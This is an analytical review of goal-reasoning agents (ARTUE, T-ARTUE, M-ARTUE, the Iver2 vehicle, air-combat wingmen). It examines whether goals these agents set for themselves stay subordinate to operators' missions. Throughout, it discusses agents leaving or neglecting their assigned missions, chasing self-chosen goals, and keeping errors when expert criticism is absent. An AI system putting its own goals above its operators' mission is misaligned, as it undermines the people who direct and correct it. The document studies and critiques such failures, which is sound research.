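Klenk and colleagues report that ARTUE outperformed both baselines, the off-line planner and the replanner, in scenarios that required reasoning about unobserved objects and facts and in scenarios "presenting opportunities outside the scope of its current mission". According to Paredes and Ruml, the version with goal reasoning won in all three Battle of Survival scenarios. McKenney and Ruml describe the tests in Scouting, SubHunt and Iceberg as successful.

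Molineaux and colleagues also concluded that each of ARTUE's components (planning, monitoring, explanation, goal generation and goal management) was necessary and contributed to its performance. McKenney and Ruml confirm that ARTUE did worse without its goal reasoning component, but they consider this weak evidence that such a component is needed at all.

The abstracts of the two studies and these later accounts give the direction of the results but not their size. They contain no scores, numbers of trials, scoring formulas or significance tests, and they do not list the ablated versions or how far each one's score fell. Readers cannot tell from these sources whether ARTUE won by 5 percent or by a factor of three, or whether removing explanation lowered its score more than removing goal formulation. The second comparison would help show how much of the advantage came from changing goals.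 Paredes and Ruml remark that the most successful behavior in these scenarios involved responding to factors the agent could not observe, which is some reason to think that explanation accounted for a large share of the advantage.

### What the Scouting score rewarded

McKenney and Ruml mention that the agent in Scouting received a reward for destroying the submarine. This changes how one should read the result, because the agent's mission was to identify ships, and its score therefore counted a goal that it had to form for itself.

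A made-up scoring rule shows how much can hang on this. Let each identified ship be worth 5 points and the submarine w points, so that an agent that identifies n ships scores

S = 5n + wk

where k is 1 if it destroys the submarine and 0 otherwise. Suppose that there are ten ships, and that the submarine fires once and withdraws. REPLAN ignores it and identifies nine ships, for 45 points. ARTUE spends part of its time on the hunt, identifies six ships and destroys the submarine, for 30 + w points. If w is 50, ARTUE wins by 80 to 45. If w is 0, it loses by 30 to 45. ARTUE has behaved in exactly the same way in both cases, and the result flips when w passes 15.

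The submarine could also endanger the mission. Suppose it stays in the area and sinks REPLAN's ships, so that REPLAN identifies only four vessels and scores 20. ARTUE's six identifications are worth 30, so it wins even if w is 0. Here the self-generated goal served the mission, and a score that counted only identified ships would have shown this. Adding a reward for the submarine obscures it, because a high total can come from a better survey or from the reward alone. Reporting the two parts of the score separately would distinguish these cases.

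Even if ARTUE identified clearly more ships than the agents with fixed goals, that would not show whether its self-chosen goals are subordinate to the survey. ARTUE ranks its goals without estimating how many ships it will fail to identify during the hunt, so it would attack in either version of the example. Whether the attack helps the survey depends on what the submarine does next.

Rewarding the attack was a reasonable choice, because a captain whose ships have just come under fire would very probably want the submarine destroyed, whatever the day's orders were. The score can be read as a stand-in for the operator's wider priorities, in which case ARTUE's new goal was subordinate to them. But the good result shows only that the experts who wrote ARTUE's principles agreed with the scorer.

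The principles also gave ARTUE information that the baselines lacked. In effect, ARTUE had a standing instruction to destroy a submarine that attacks, while REPLAN had only the order to identify ships. The experimenters could have added that instruction to REPLAN's order. If REPLAN had then matched ARTUE, the original gap would have come from incomplete instructions. If ARTUE had still done better, the case for letting an agent form goals during the mission would be stronger. Either way, ARTUE would have a practical advantage when many surprises are possible, because experts can write its principles once and reuse them under different orders.

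Klenk and colleagues refer to opportunities outside the scope of the mission, which suggests that Scouting was not an isolated case. A fixed-goal agent can take such an opportunity only by accident. If the score gives credit for it, an agent that can leave its mission starts with an advantage, and the trials then measure how well it uses that freedom when it should. The trials are good evidence that changing goals helps when the scorer already values the new goal, but they don't show that ARTUE would refuse a goal that harmed its mission.

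### Whether any scenario contained a real conflict

The three strategy-game scenarios, as Paredes and Ruml describe them, give the agent little opportunity to act against its mission. A nearer titanium deposit serves the same purpose as a distant one. Deploying defenders takes resources, but they protect the harvester that the mission depends on. In Exploration, the agent should drop a goal that it cannot achieve anyway.

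Goals do compete in the naval scenarios. In Scouting, time spent on the submarine is taken from identifying ships, and in Iceberg, a rescue delays the cargo. However, the researchers seem to have regarded the new goal as the right choice. Powell and colleagues illustrate expert criticism with an agent that has learned to resume its cargo run after a storm. When a nearby ship asks for help, the agent carries on toward its destination, and the expert tells it that it should have chosen to render aid. The agent's mistake in this example is keeping to its mission, whereas a test of subordination has to look for an agent that wrongly abandons its mission.

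SubHunt could have exposed one failure of that kind. Suppose the submarine lays three mines an hour, the agent can clear two, and sweeping ranks above hunting. The number of uncleared mines grows by one every hour, so the agent never finishes sweeping and never hunts the submarine. A score that gave enough weight to destroying the submarine would penalize this heavily. The scenario might therefore reveal a self-generated goal that crowds out the mission, but only if the experts had ranked the two goals badly. With a sensible ranking, ARTUE hunts the submarine and avoids the problem.

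In none of the six scenarios, as these accounts describe them, was adopting the new goal the wrong decision.

### A trial that could catch the failure

Scouting needs only small changes to become such a trial. Suppose the operator wants the agent to identify a particular ship, which will leave the area in two hours. A submarine attacks, misses and withdraws. The agent has one helicopter, which can either look for the ship or hunt the submarine, and the hunt would take three hours. The agent must know the deadline, have a principle that generates the goal of hunting the submarine, and be able to carry out the hunt. Otherwise it could pass without ever weighing the hunt against the operator's goal.

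An agent that never changes its goals would pass this trial easily, so the test also needs a version in which attacking is the right choice. The simplest way to create one is to remove only the deadline, which gives the agent time for both the ship and the submarine. In both versions, the ship is worth 100 points and the submarine 20. REPLAN ignores the submarine in both. An agent with a fixed ranking like ARTUE's, and with the attack ranked first, hunts the submarine in both. A subordinate agent hunts it only when it can do so without losing the ship.

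| Agent | Two-hour deadline | No deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLAN | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Fixed ranking, attack first | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Subordinate agent | 100 | 120 | 220 |

The choice of trials can decide which of the first two agents looks better. If a fraction p of the trials has the deadline, the agent that always attacks averages

20p + 120(1 − p) = 120 − 100p

against REPLAN's constant 100. It comes out ahead as long as fewer than one trial in five contains a conflict. With no conflicts at all it wins every time, and nothing in its score distinguishes it from the subordinate agent.

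An expert could correct the fixed-ranking agent by adding a principle that lowers an attack's priority when a deadline is near. This would be a legitimate improvement, but the test would then have to include conflicts the expert had not seen, because otherwise it would only check that the agent follows the new rule. For example, the test could replace the submarine with a distress call that other ships are already answering, or the deadline with a fuel shortage.

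Destroying the submarine could also score zero, so that an attack improves the score only through its effect on the mission. McKenney and Ruml took roughly this approach in their naval test. Their agent loses points when submarines damage the cargo ships it is protecting, and gains none for sinking a submarine. An agent scored this way has no reason to chase a submarine that threatens nobody, and the wasted movement counts against it if it does.

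An agent can still earn a full score after choosing the wrong goal. It might choose to hunt the submarine and happen to pass the ship it was supposed to identify. The experimenters would need to record which goal the agent was pursuing at each point as well as what it achieved. They would also need a fair number of conflicts. Even if an agent chose correctly in all of 30 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be almost 10 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

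## Replacing hand-written goal rules: T-ARTUE and M-ARTUE

An expert has to write each principle added to correct a bad choice, and must first imagine the situation that calls for it. The storm rule is only one line, so writing a rule is easier than noticing that it is missing. If just 40 true-or-false facts described a situation in the TAO Sandbox, there would be 2⁴⁰ combinations, a little over a trillion. A few general principles can cover most of them, but nobody can check them all for exceptions such as the vaccines.

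Powell and colleagues built T-ARTUE, a trainable version of ARTUE that learns from an expert which goal suits which situation. *Domain-Independent Heuristics for Goal Formulation* (Wilson, Molineaux and Aha, 2013) presents M-ARTUE (Motivated ARTUE), which instead ranks possible goals by a few built-in motives and needs no domain-specific goal rules. Both agents replace the part of ARTUE in which experts had recorded, however crudely, what an operator would want.

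### Cases in place of principles

T-ARTUE stores its experience as cases. A case pairs a problem with a solution:

c = ({s, d, e}, {g, i})

The problem consists of the state s, the discrepancy d and the agent's explanation e at the time. The solution is the goal g and its intensity i. Other researchers had already used stored cases to choose goals in video games. For example, EISBot, described in the survey in Aha's workshop volume, took its goals from recordings of expert play in the strategy game StarCraft. T-ARTUE instead collects its cases by asking an expert questions during a mission.

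When a discrepancy arises, T-ARTUE compares the present situation with every stored case and reuses the goal of the most similar one. Each fact in a case has a weight, which starts at 1. The similarity is the share of the case's total weight that the present situation matches:

sim = (weight of the case's facts that hold now) / (weight of all the case's facts)

In an example from Powell and colleagues, a case for seeking shelter includes (storm-signs) and a helicopter's two coordinates, which are irrelevant to shelter. Suppose the case contains only these three facts. If both coordinates have changed by the next storm, only one of the three facts matches and the similarity is 1/3. If the agent learns to reduce each coordinate's weight from 1 to 0.1, the similarity rises to 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

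| Present situation | All weights at 1 | Helicopter weights at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, helicopter elsewhere | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Fine weather, helicopter in its old position | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The second row shows why the weights matter. With equal weights, a calm day with the helicopter in its old position resembles the stored storm twice as closely as a real storm does, so the ship would head for harbor in good weather.

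A high similarity is harder to reach in a real case, which has 40 to 70 facts. If (storm-signs) keeps its weight of 1, and 39 irrelevant facts weighted 0.1 each all fail to match, the similarity is only 1/4.9, or about 0.2. The irrelevant weights have to fall to around 0.01 before the similarity passes 0.7.

Another formula adjusts the similarity for the case's intensity. Powell and colleagues chose its constants so that an important but poorly matched goal would not override a less important, well-matched one. In ARTUE a principle either applied or it didn't, and intensity then determined the order of the goals. T-ARTUE can choose the cargo run over a rescue if the situation only slightly resembles earlier rescues, even though the expert gave rescue the higher intensity.

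### Questions and confirmations

T-ARTUE is more likely to ask the expert when its best case is less similar to the current situation, and it always asks at the start, when it has no cases. If the chance of asking were 1 minus the similarity, T-ARTUE would ask about the storm in the example two times in three with equal weights and one time in six after the weights changed.

In a goal query, the agent shows the expert a full description of the current state and a list of the goal types its planner accepts. The expert answers with a goal and its intensity, which T-ARTUE stores as a new case. The list preserves one of ARTUE's safeguards, since the expert cannot teach the agent a type of goal that the planner doesn't already handle.

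T-ARTUE can ask the expert only about the situation it is in. Many learning programs choose the most informative example to ask about, but an agent on a mission meets situations in whatever order they come. T-ARTUE cannot ask in advance whether a rescue would still come first if the ship were carrying vaccines, so it gets no answer from the expert if that conflict never occurs in training.

The agent can also propose a generalization and ask the expert to confirm it. It finds candidates with Apriori, an algorithm from 1994 for finding items that often occur together. Among cases with the same goal, Apriori first looks for single facts that appear in at least three cases, then for pairs built from those facts, then for larger combinations, until no combination is frequent enough. The largest ones become the conditions of proposed rules, for example

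(storm-signs) → (sheltered ship1)

A proposed rule can include coincidences. If a tanker happened to be nearby in the first three storms, the rule would require both a storm and a tanker, and the expert would have to spot the error. The expert can confirm any of the proposals or reject them all. If the expert rejects them all, he or she must supply a goal and an intensity, which become a new case.

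Once the expert confirms a rule, T-ARTUE adjusts the weights in every case the rule matches. It uses gradient descent on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.6, to move each weight toward the probability that its fact appears in the confirmed rules. Under the usual convention for squared error, each update reduces the difference by 60 percent. The weight of an irrelevant fact then falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064 over three updates, and the similarity in the three-fact storm example rises from 0.33 to 0.56, 0.76 and 0.89.

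### Criticism after the trial

T-ARTUE asks both kinds of question only when it is in doubt, but the expert can criticize its choices whether or not it was. After a trial, the expert can ask T-ARTUE to justify its choices over some period, and the agent lists the situations, the goals it chose and the facts that influenced each choice. The expert can then recommend a different goal for a given moment. If the goal was right but the reasons were wrong, the expert can instead point out which facts should have counted, such as the signs of a storm but not the helicopter's position.

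T-ARTUE turns the criticism into rules and adjusts its weights to match. The expert does not confirm these rules at the time, so they may be wrong too, but criticism after a later trial can correct them.

### When the rescue is over

Powell and colleagues saw that T-ARTUE did not resume its voyage after a rescue. This failure came from how it matched cases. The cases that recommended heading for port either did not include the fact (rescued ship2) or gave it too little weight.

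For example, suppose the rescue case has three features: ship2 is foundering, ship1 is close beside it and the sea is calm. The port case was recorded at departure, with ship1 in harbor, a tug alongside and a calm sea. Once the survivors are aboard, ship2 is no longer foundering, but ship1 is still beside it and the sea is still calm. The rescue case matches on two of its three features and scores 2/3, while the port case matches only on the calm sea and scores 1/3. On similarity alone, T-ARTUE chooses the rescue goal again, even though nobody is left to rescue.

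This is one of the few real failures in these experiments to keep a self-chosen goal subordinate to the mission. The agent did not return to its mission after the goal had stopped serving any purpose, because it had not learned to resume the voyage once a rescue was finished, not because it valued rescue above cargo at that point. Unlike ARTUE, T-ARTUE has to learn when to resume its mission, just as it learns when to seek shelter.

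Criticism fixes the problem by adding a case for heading to port that contains (rescued ship2). A designer could also have fixed it without learning, by having the agent restore the mission goal whenever a self-generated goal comes true. That rule would work from the first trial, when the case base is still empty.

### Thirty trials with an automatic expert

Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE in SubHunt and Iceberg, two of the naval scenarios that ARTUE had already played. They made ten training runs per scenario, each with 30 trials under randomly generated conditions. Instead of using a human expert, they wrote programs, which they call oracles, to answer the agent's questions and, in the main test, to criticize every mistake.

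The baseline was ARTUE, playing under the same conditions with its hand-written principles. T-ARTUE maintained 90 percent of ARTUE's "optimum" performance after 5 trials in SubHunt and 15 in Iceberg. It asked an average of 26.9 questions per run in SubHunt and 11.2 in Iceberg.

The agent learned quickly and asked few enough questions for a person to answer. In Iceberg, it asked 90 percent of its questions in the first ten trials and only about one in the remaining twenty, when it was choosing its goals almost unaided. In SubHunt, it spread its questions more evenly, at nearly one per trial, and Powell and colleagues left the reason for later research. The oracle's answers affected the same trials that the researchers scored, so some of the 90 percent result in SubHunt may reflect the oracle's advice during a trial rather than knowledge the agent had acquired. A final set of trials without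 the oracle would have separated the two.

The oracles were also better teachers than most officers would be. They answered every question, and in the main test they caught every mistake, even though each situation involved dozens of facts. A tired instructor might confirm a plausible rule without noticing the tanker in it, and so teach the agent something false.

Comparing T-ARTUE with ARTUE shows how well the learner matched the experts' principles. If those principles ranked a rescue too high for some cargo, a learner that copied the mistake would score well. The mistake would also be harder for a reviewer to find in T-ARTUE's weights than in ARTUE's short list of principles and single ranking. If each of the about 27 questions in SubHunt produced one case, T-ARTUE would have between 1,080 and 1,890 weights.

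### Taking the criticism away

An agent is more useful if it needs less of the expert's attention, so Powell and colleagues repeated the training with different probabilities (0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1) that the oracle would notice and criticize a wrong goal. With less criticism, T-ARTUE took longer to reach the same level of performance, but its long-term performance did not suffer severely. With no criticism, it sometimes never reached a high level, and training could end in what the researchers call catastrophic failure.

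They trace this to an incorrect assumption that the agent makes early on and cannot correct by asking questions. The agent asks when a situation looks unfamiliar, so if it has wrongly learned to treat a situation as familiar, it is unlikely to ask. The similarity formula makes this worse because it counts only the facts in the stored case. Suppose a case recommends carrying on to port in calm weather, and one day every fact in that case holds, but a nearby ship is also calling for help. The distress call is not in the stored case, so it does not lower the score. Before any adjustment for intensity, the similarity is still 1, the maximum, and the agent sails past without asking. The same flaw could keep an agent on a self-generated goal after a new order or a new danger had made that goal wrong.

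A little arithmetic suggests why even occasional criticism helped so much. Assume that an error recurs once in every trial, that the expert notices it with probability p, and that one criticism cures it. The chance that the error survives n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

After ten trials this probability is about 0.0001 for p = 0.6 and about 0.11 for p = 0.2. An expert with p = 0.2 catches a recurring mistake after five occurrences on average. If the expert never looks (p = 0), the probability stays at 1 however long the training lasts.

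Five repetitions of a mistake do little harm in a simulator. At sea, each could mean a lost crew or a missed delivery, and a conflict that arises once in a year of operations would never recur often enough for an inattentive supervisor to catch it. Powell and colleagues conclude that only a highly attentive expert can guarantee good performance. This is the study's best evidence on what keeps an agent from choosing bad goals. T-ARTUE's own questions were not enough, and it needed the expert to notice mistakes it had no reason to suspect. An agent that learned this way and then sailed out of its operator's reach would keep whatever errors the expert had missed.

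### Motives in place of an expert

M-ARTUE needs no expert to supply goal rules or criticism. According to the survey in Aha's volume, it differs from ARTUE only in how it forms goals. It evaluates each possible goal against three motives: social, opportunity and exploration. Every motive has an urgency, which depends on the current state, and a fitness, which depends on the states the agent expects to pass through if it pursues the goal.

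| Motive | Urgency | Plans with high fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Rises as time passes without the agent achieving an operator's goal | Those that achieve an operator's goal |
| Opportunity | Rises as resources run down and fewer actions remain available | Those that keep resources and future actions available |
| Exploration | Starts high and falls with time | Those that visit many new states |

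If s is the current state and X is the sequence of states that the planner expects on the way to goal g, the agent prefers the goal with the highest value of

F(g) = Σ uₘ(s) · fₘ(X)

where the sum runs over the three motives, and uₘ and fₘ are the urgency and fitness for motive m.

The functions refer only to things that every planning model contains, such as states, actions and resources, so the same motives can be used for a ship or a rover. Earlier agents had motives that were more specific to their environments. MADBot, a simulated rover, created a goal to recharge whenever its battery fell below a set level, such as 50 percent. Dora the Explorer, a robot, had motives for exploring rooms and working out what each room was for.

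M-ARTUE also considers the expected plan for each goal before choosing one, so a goal that would empty the tanks scores lower on the opportunity motive. This partly addresses McKenney and Ruml's complaint that a fixed intensity ignores circumstances, but the agent needs a plan for each goal it compares.

### The operator's goal against exploration

In M-ARTUE, the operator's goals are one of three considerations. Early in a mission, the urgency of exploration is high and social urgency has had little time to build up. By design, the agent explores first and turns to other things once it knows more.

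Suppose a rover can drive to the operator's destination or survey an unknown ridge, and the two plans are equally good on opportunity. Driving to the destination has a social fitness of 1 and an exploration fitness of 0.2, and the survey has 0 and 1. Let the social urgency be 0.2 + 0.1t after t steps, and the exploration urgency 1 − 0.1t. (All these numbers are illustrative.) The destination wins when

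(0.2 + 0.1t) + 0.2(1 − 0.1t) > 1 − 0.1t

which holds once t exceeds 3.3. A rover that reconsiders its goal at every step therefore spends its first four actions on the ridge. If it has ten actions in all and the drive takes seven, it no longer has time to reach the destination, although it could have arrived with three actions to spare.

By this report's definition, the survey is not subordinate to the mission, because the motive rewards new states whether or not they help the agent reach its destination. Exploration might well help, for example by revealing a hazard on the route, but the motive would reward a useless detour just as much.

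Social urgency offers a protection against endless postponement that ARTUE lacked, because the pressure to achieve an operator's goal grows the longer the agent neglects it. If exploration and opportunity together add at most 2 points to a rival goal, the operator's goal in this example must win by step 19. This argument fails if social urgency has a ceiling, and step 19 may still be too late.

The motive also does little to distinguish important goals from trivial ones. Any plan that achieves an operator's goal scores well on it, so an agent with one trivial goal and one vital goal can satisfy the motive by achieving the trivial one.

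The opportunity motive can also conflict with the mission. Its urgency rises as fuel runs low, making the agent more likely to choose a plan that stays put and saves fuel over one that finishes the job. An operator might agree with that choice if the vehicle is expensive and the mission is minor, but it would be wrong on a mission worth losing the vehicle for. The agent can't determine from its three motives which kind of mission it is on.

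Unlike the rules written by ARTUE's experts, the motives also give M-ARTUE no reason to save the crew of a stranger's sinking ship unless an operator or teammate asks. In a scenario like Iceberg, the opportunity motive might send M-ARTUE's own ship to shelter, but M-ARTUE would weigh the rescue against other goals as a detour with no value of its own. The experts' rules were narrow, but they included some of the operator's wider priorities, which are missing from motives general enough to fit any domain.

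Later work has tried to restore some of this. The NRL group proposed another motive, the desire to establish trust with the operator, though the other motives could still outweigh it in a weighted sum. Addison's *La VIDA* considers agents on long deployments whose goals become invalid when they have little guidance on what to do next. It calls for new goals that are broadly useful and draw on the agent's existing skills, but also align with societal norms.

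When M-ARTUE appeared, a robot planner called SapaReplan already had a stricter arrangement. Mark Wilson and five co-authors explain in Aha's volume that SapaReplan separates required "hard" goals from optional "soft" ones. It may pursue a soft goal only temporarily and must not let it interfere with a hard goal. Wilson and his co-authors contrast this with their own use of GDA, which allows an agent to suspend a goal indefinitely. SapaReplan's rule comes close to defining subordination, and M-ARTUE's weighted sum has no equivalent rule.

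### Rovers instead of ships

The researchers tested M-ARTUE in a simulation based on Mars rovers, not a naval one. The agent had to move up to three rovers to given destinations on a map with hazards, within a fixed number of actions. The tests had three levels of difficulty, based on how common the hazards were. M-ARTUE, which had no hand-written knowledge about which goals to choose, performed about as well as ARTUE at all three levels.

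The rover task tested subordination better than Scouting, which rewarded sinking the submarine. The objective was to reach the operator's destinations, and actions were limited, so a rover that wandered off for too long would fail. M-ARTUE's result suggests that its tendency to explore did not lead it to reach many fewer destinations than ARTUE.

This result does not show that M-ARTUE put reaching destinations ahead of exploration when the two conflicted. The action limit may have been loose enough for the rovers to explore first and still arrive, in which case the order of their goals made no difference. The comparison with ARTUE cannot resolve this, because ARTUE also formed its own goals and may have missed destinations for other reasons. Running M-ARTUE with and without the exploration motive, under both a tight and a loose action limit, would have shown how many destinations the rovers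 missed because of detours.

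## ARTUE's successors on an underwater vehicle and in simulated air combat

M-ARTUE's rovers and ARTUE's ships were simulated. Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) installed a descendant of ARTUE on a real vehicle, an uncrewed submarine called the Iver2. They describe the work as preliminary and the scenario as notional. In the scenario, the vehicle is conducting a survey when it unexpectedly detects a surface vessel that may be hostile.

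An underwater vehicle is a natural candidate for GDA because its operator often cannot reach it. Aha points out that such a vehicle may be out of contact for weeks and that its sonar gives it only a sparse picture of its surroundings. *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics* (Roberts, Vattam and colleagues, 2014), written while the project was still being planned, explains why the vehicle might need to change its goals. Suppose it is measuring the salinity of the water when a ship approaches. A motion planner would probably keep measuring while avoiding a collision. The operator might prefer the vehicle to communicate with the ship, hide from it, or stop measuring and return to report. The right choice depends on the location, the mission and whose ship it is, although in the trials that followed it depended on a single sound.

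### The survey and the surface vessel

The Iver2 weighs 19 kilograms and has a top speed of about 2 meters per second. Its operators gave it three mission goals: reach a starting point, survey a region from there, and return to its launch point. The vehicle surveyed the region in parallel lines, a pattern used to look for mines.

The simulated surface vessel started in the middle of the survey region, waited long enough for the Iver2 to encounter it, and then left for one of two areas. In every trial it gave off engine noise that the Iver2 could detect within a certain radius. In the hostile trials it also sent out sonar pings, which indicated that it was searching for the Iver2.

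The plan predicts neither sound, so both are discrepancies that the agent has to explain. It attributes engine noise to a vessel within range. No rule links that conclusion to a goal, so the survey continues. The agent attributes a ping to a hostile vessel within range, and a rule then produces a high-priority goal of retreating to a "safe point". As in ARTUE, the goal with the highest priority goes to the planner. The Iver2 goes to the safe point and circles there until it no longer detects pings. The agent then concludes that the hostile vessel has gone and resumes the survey.

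The agent passes its commands to IvP Helm, an existing motion controller that chooses the vehicle's heading, speed and depth to avoid collisions. IvP Helm handles collision avoidance whichever goal the agent is pursuing, which limits how the agent can carry out its goals.

### How DiscoverHistory explains a surprise

The agent generates its explanations with DiscoverHistory, which searches for plausible past events and had replaced ARTUE's original method. *DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) uses the Mars rover Opportunity as its motivating example. In May 2005 the rover was crossing a dune and moved less than its operators expected. They could not see its surroundings fully, but they inferred that it was stuck in loose soil and planned an escape.

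In the algorithm's version of this problem, a rover at location L0 is ordered to drive to L1. The model predicts an event that moves the rover to L1, but the next observation shows it at L0. DiscoverHistory could add another movement that takes the rover away from L1, but this would create a new contradiction because that movement requires the rover to be attempting a move at the time, and it was not.

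The algorithm could instead remove the predicted movement, but it must then explain why the movement did not happen by finding a precondition that did not hold. One precondition is that there is no sand pit at L0. The agent cannot observe pits, so it can assume that one was there from the start without contradicting anything else. The rover can now plan to dig itself out, whereas an agent that only replanned might order the same move again.

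DiscoverHistory selects the explanation that needs the fewest changes to the agent's original account, and if several tie, the agent takes the first. It does not estimate how probable each explanation is. Suppose the Iver2's model allowed for fishing boats that use sonar to find fish. A fishing boat and a hostile vessel might each explain a ping with one assumption, and the agent would take whichever explanation came first, even though only the hostile vessel calls for a retreat.

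The 2012 study also compared two agents in a way that ARTUE's trials had not. Both agents replanned for fixed goals, but only one explained what had gone wrong. Each attempted 25 randomly generated problems in a rover simulation and 25 in a satellite simulation.

| Simulation | Goals completed without explanation | Goals completed with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Satellites | 52.5% | 76.0% |

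Each rover problem had three goals. The explaining agent completed 59 of the 75 goals, and the other agent completed 49. Both agents completed every goal when there were no hidden obstacles. At the highest difficulty, where each hidden condition had a 0.3 chance of affecting a location, the explaining agent completed about 50 percent more goals. An agent can therefore gain a good deal from understanding a surprise, even if it doesn't change its goals. These figures don't transfer to the TAO Sandbox, but they make it more plausible that explanation accounted for part of ARTUE's lead over REPLAN.

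*Continuous Explanation Generation in a Multi-Agent Domain* (Molineaux and Aha, 2015) extended the algorithm to the actions of other agents, and the Iver2 runs a C++ reimplementation of this version. Unlike an event, an action needs no cause in the explanation, so the algorithm can assume that an action happened at any moment when it was possible. This suits a ping, which a crew sends when it chooses. It also means the algorithm can assume that another vessel acted without finding a motive.

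### Expectations with room for error

ARTUE counted any mismatch with its expectations as a discrepancy, however small. That is a serious nuisance on a real vehicle, whose measured position will almost never equal the predicted one exactly. The Iver2's planner, PHOBOS, therefore predicts a range of acceptable values for each action. If the plan puts the vehicle at position x̂ and the tolerance is τ, a measured position x is a discrepancy only when

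|x − x̂| > τ

Suppose measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 meter. A tolerance of 2 meters gives a false alarm about once in 22 readings, so a run of 100 readings will almost certainly contain at least one. With a tolerance of 4 meters, the chance of any false alarm in 100 readings falls to about 0.6 percent. But if a current has pushed the vehicle 2 meters off course, about 98 readings in 100 will still fall within the wider tolerance.

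False alarms can disrupt the mission as well as reduce efficiency, because every discrepancy starts the process that can end in a new goal. Tolerance ranges prevent many false alarms that might otherwise lead the agent to leave its survey for no reason. The agent can still detect the surface vessel, because the ranges apply only to numbers, and a ping is either present or absent.

The trials in the water were an easier test of this part of the design than a week in strong currents would be. Aha reports that the sea was calm, that the missions were too short for the position readings to drift significantly, and that wide ranges covered the remaining noise.

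### Twenty-five simulated trials and six in the water

The researchers first ran 25 trials in simulation, randomly varying whether the vessel was hostile, the route it took and other conditions. The agent responded as intended every time. They then took the Iver2 to NRL's Chesapeake Bay Detachment and ran six more trials, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. The vehicle traveled at the surface or at a depth of 0.75 meters. In each trial, the agent again detected the vessel, explained the sounds and formed the right goal.

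The trials in the bay showed that a goal reasoning agent could run on a small vehicle's single-core processor and control its movements through real water. The surface vessel and the sonar input were still simulated, and the input reached the agent already classified as "engine noise" or "active pings", so the trials did not test whether the Iver2 could pick out a ping in a noisy sea or tell a hostile one from a harmless one. Wilson and colleagues conclude only that GDA can reason about this scenario with the computing power typically available on such vehicles.

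The samples are also small. Six successes in six independent trials are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 39 percent. For 25 successes in 25 trials, the upper limit is 11 percent, and it applies only to conditions like the simulated ones.

The Iver2 agent formed the goal of retreating, pursued it while the threat lasted, and returned to its survey mission when the threat had passed. That return is the most relevant result for subordination. T-ARTUE had at first failed at the equivalent step.

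That depends on the agent knowing when the reason no longer applies, and it treats silence as evidence that the hostile vessel has left. This inference was correct in these trials. But a real crew might switch off its sonar and listen. If the vessel's engines were still running, the agent's rules would classify it as neutral and send the Iver2 back to work beside it.

The agent also deserves some credit for the neutral trials, where it correctly continued its survey after detecting engine noise that its plan did not predict. But it had no rule that turned engine noise into a goal, so it never had to weigh the survey against another goal. It could still have failed by detecting pings that were not there or by explaining the noise wrongly.

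### When retreat would be the wrong choice

Retreat always outranked the survey. The researchers had defined retreat in advance as the appropriate response in every trial with pings, so the trials tested whether the agent followed their rule. They could not show whether the agent would keep surveying when the operator would have wanted it to.

Suppose the Iver2 is looking for mines in a channel that a troop ship will use at noon, and another vessel starts pinging at ten. If the Iver2 retreats until that vessel leaves, the troop ship may have to sail through unchecked water, and its captain would probably rather lose a 19-kilogram vehicle. The agent would still retreat, because it hears the same pings and reaches the same correct explanation.

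A simple calculation shows what a fixed priority leaves out. Let W be the value of finishing the survey on time and V the value of the vehicle. If the Iver2 stays, it is lost with probability q, and the survey is lost with it. If it retreats, it is safe but misses the deadline with probability r. Staying is better when

(1 − q)W − qV > (1 − r)W

which simplifies to

(r − q)W > qV

Suppose q is 0.1. If a retreat would almost certainly miss the deadline (r = 0.9), the vehicle should stay whenever the survey is worth more than an eighth as much as the vehicle. If there is plenty of time (r = 0.15), it should stay only if the survey is worth more than twice as much as the vehicle. The Iver2's retreat rule did not include q, r, the value of the survey or the value of the vehicle.

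The agent also had no way to decide that it had waited long enough. For example, a vehicle with eight hours of power and a six-hour mission can spend two hours hiding. If the pings continue into a third hour, it can no longer finish the mission, but it still waits because of how its goals are ranked. The agent might have used the time to survey the far end of the region, but it had no such goal to choose.

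In *A Goal Reasoning Model for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Wilson and Aha (2021) make much the same criticism of this earlier agent. They call its choice of goals "reactive and myopic" because it picked an immediate goal without assessing the effect on later ones and had no accurate estimates of the resources its plans would use. In their example, a vehicle that stops to learn more about a passing vessel has to estimate whether it will have enough power left for its survey. For this reason, their later model, which also covers teams of vehicles, chooses whole sequences of goals.

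The tests planned after the Chesapeake Bay trials included real sensors, hardware faults, several surface vessels and more goals, including reporting events of interest to the operator. That last goal could have helped with the troop ship, because a vehicle that can reach its operator does not have to guess which of the two losses the operator would accept.

### Wingmen for a human pilot

The Tactical Battle Manager (TBM), another agent from NRL and Knexus, controls uncrewed aircraft that fly as wingmen to a human pilot in simulated air combat beyond visual range. The opposing teams start far apart and fire missiles with a range of about 50 kilometers. Roberts and colleagues observe that the pilot, who is also flying an aircraft, cannot supervise the wingmen constantly, and that some decisions must be made within seconds.

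The TBM's goals take a different form from ARTUE's. Its designers gave it a fixed set of desires, such as keeping its own aircraft safe and disrupting the enemy's movements. For each desire, a function scores the present situation between 0 and 1. A goal is a list of preferred scores,

g = ⟨pref₁, …, prefₘ⟩

and the planner looks for the plan whose predicted outcome fits them best.

Suppose the TBM has two desires, safety and disruption, and chooses the plan whose predicted scores are closest to its goal in straight-line distance. The numbers and the distance measure here are illustrative. Plan A stays well away from the enemy and should score ⟨0.8, 0.6⟩. Plan B is an attack and should score ⟨0.4, 0.95⟩. Under a cautious goal of ⟨0.9, 0.5⟩, plan A is 0.14 away and plan B is 0.67 away, so the TBM chooses plan A. If the goal changes to ⟨0.4, 0.9⟩, plan B is only 0.05 away and plan A is 0.5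 away, so the TBM attacks.

This design lets the agent change how much safety or disruption it aims for, but not add a desire that its designers left out. The same two desires can still justify either running away or flying straight at the enemy, so protection of the mission has to come from whatever sets the preferred scores.

Some of that protection comes from the pre-mission briefing, which prioritizes goals, for example by putting a certain enemy aircraft above all other targets. The briefing can change from one mission to the next, whereas ARTUE's experts fixed their ranking before anyone knew the orders.

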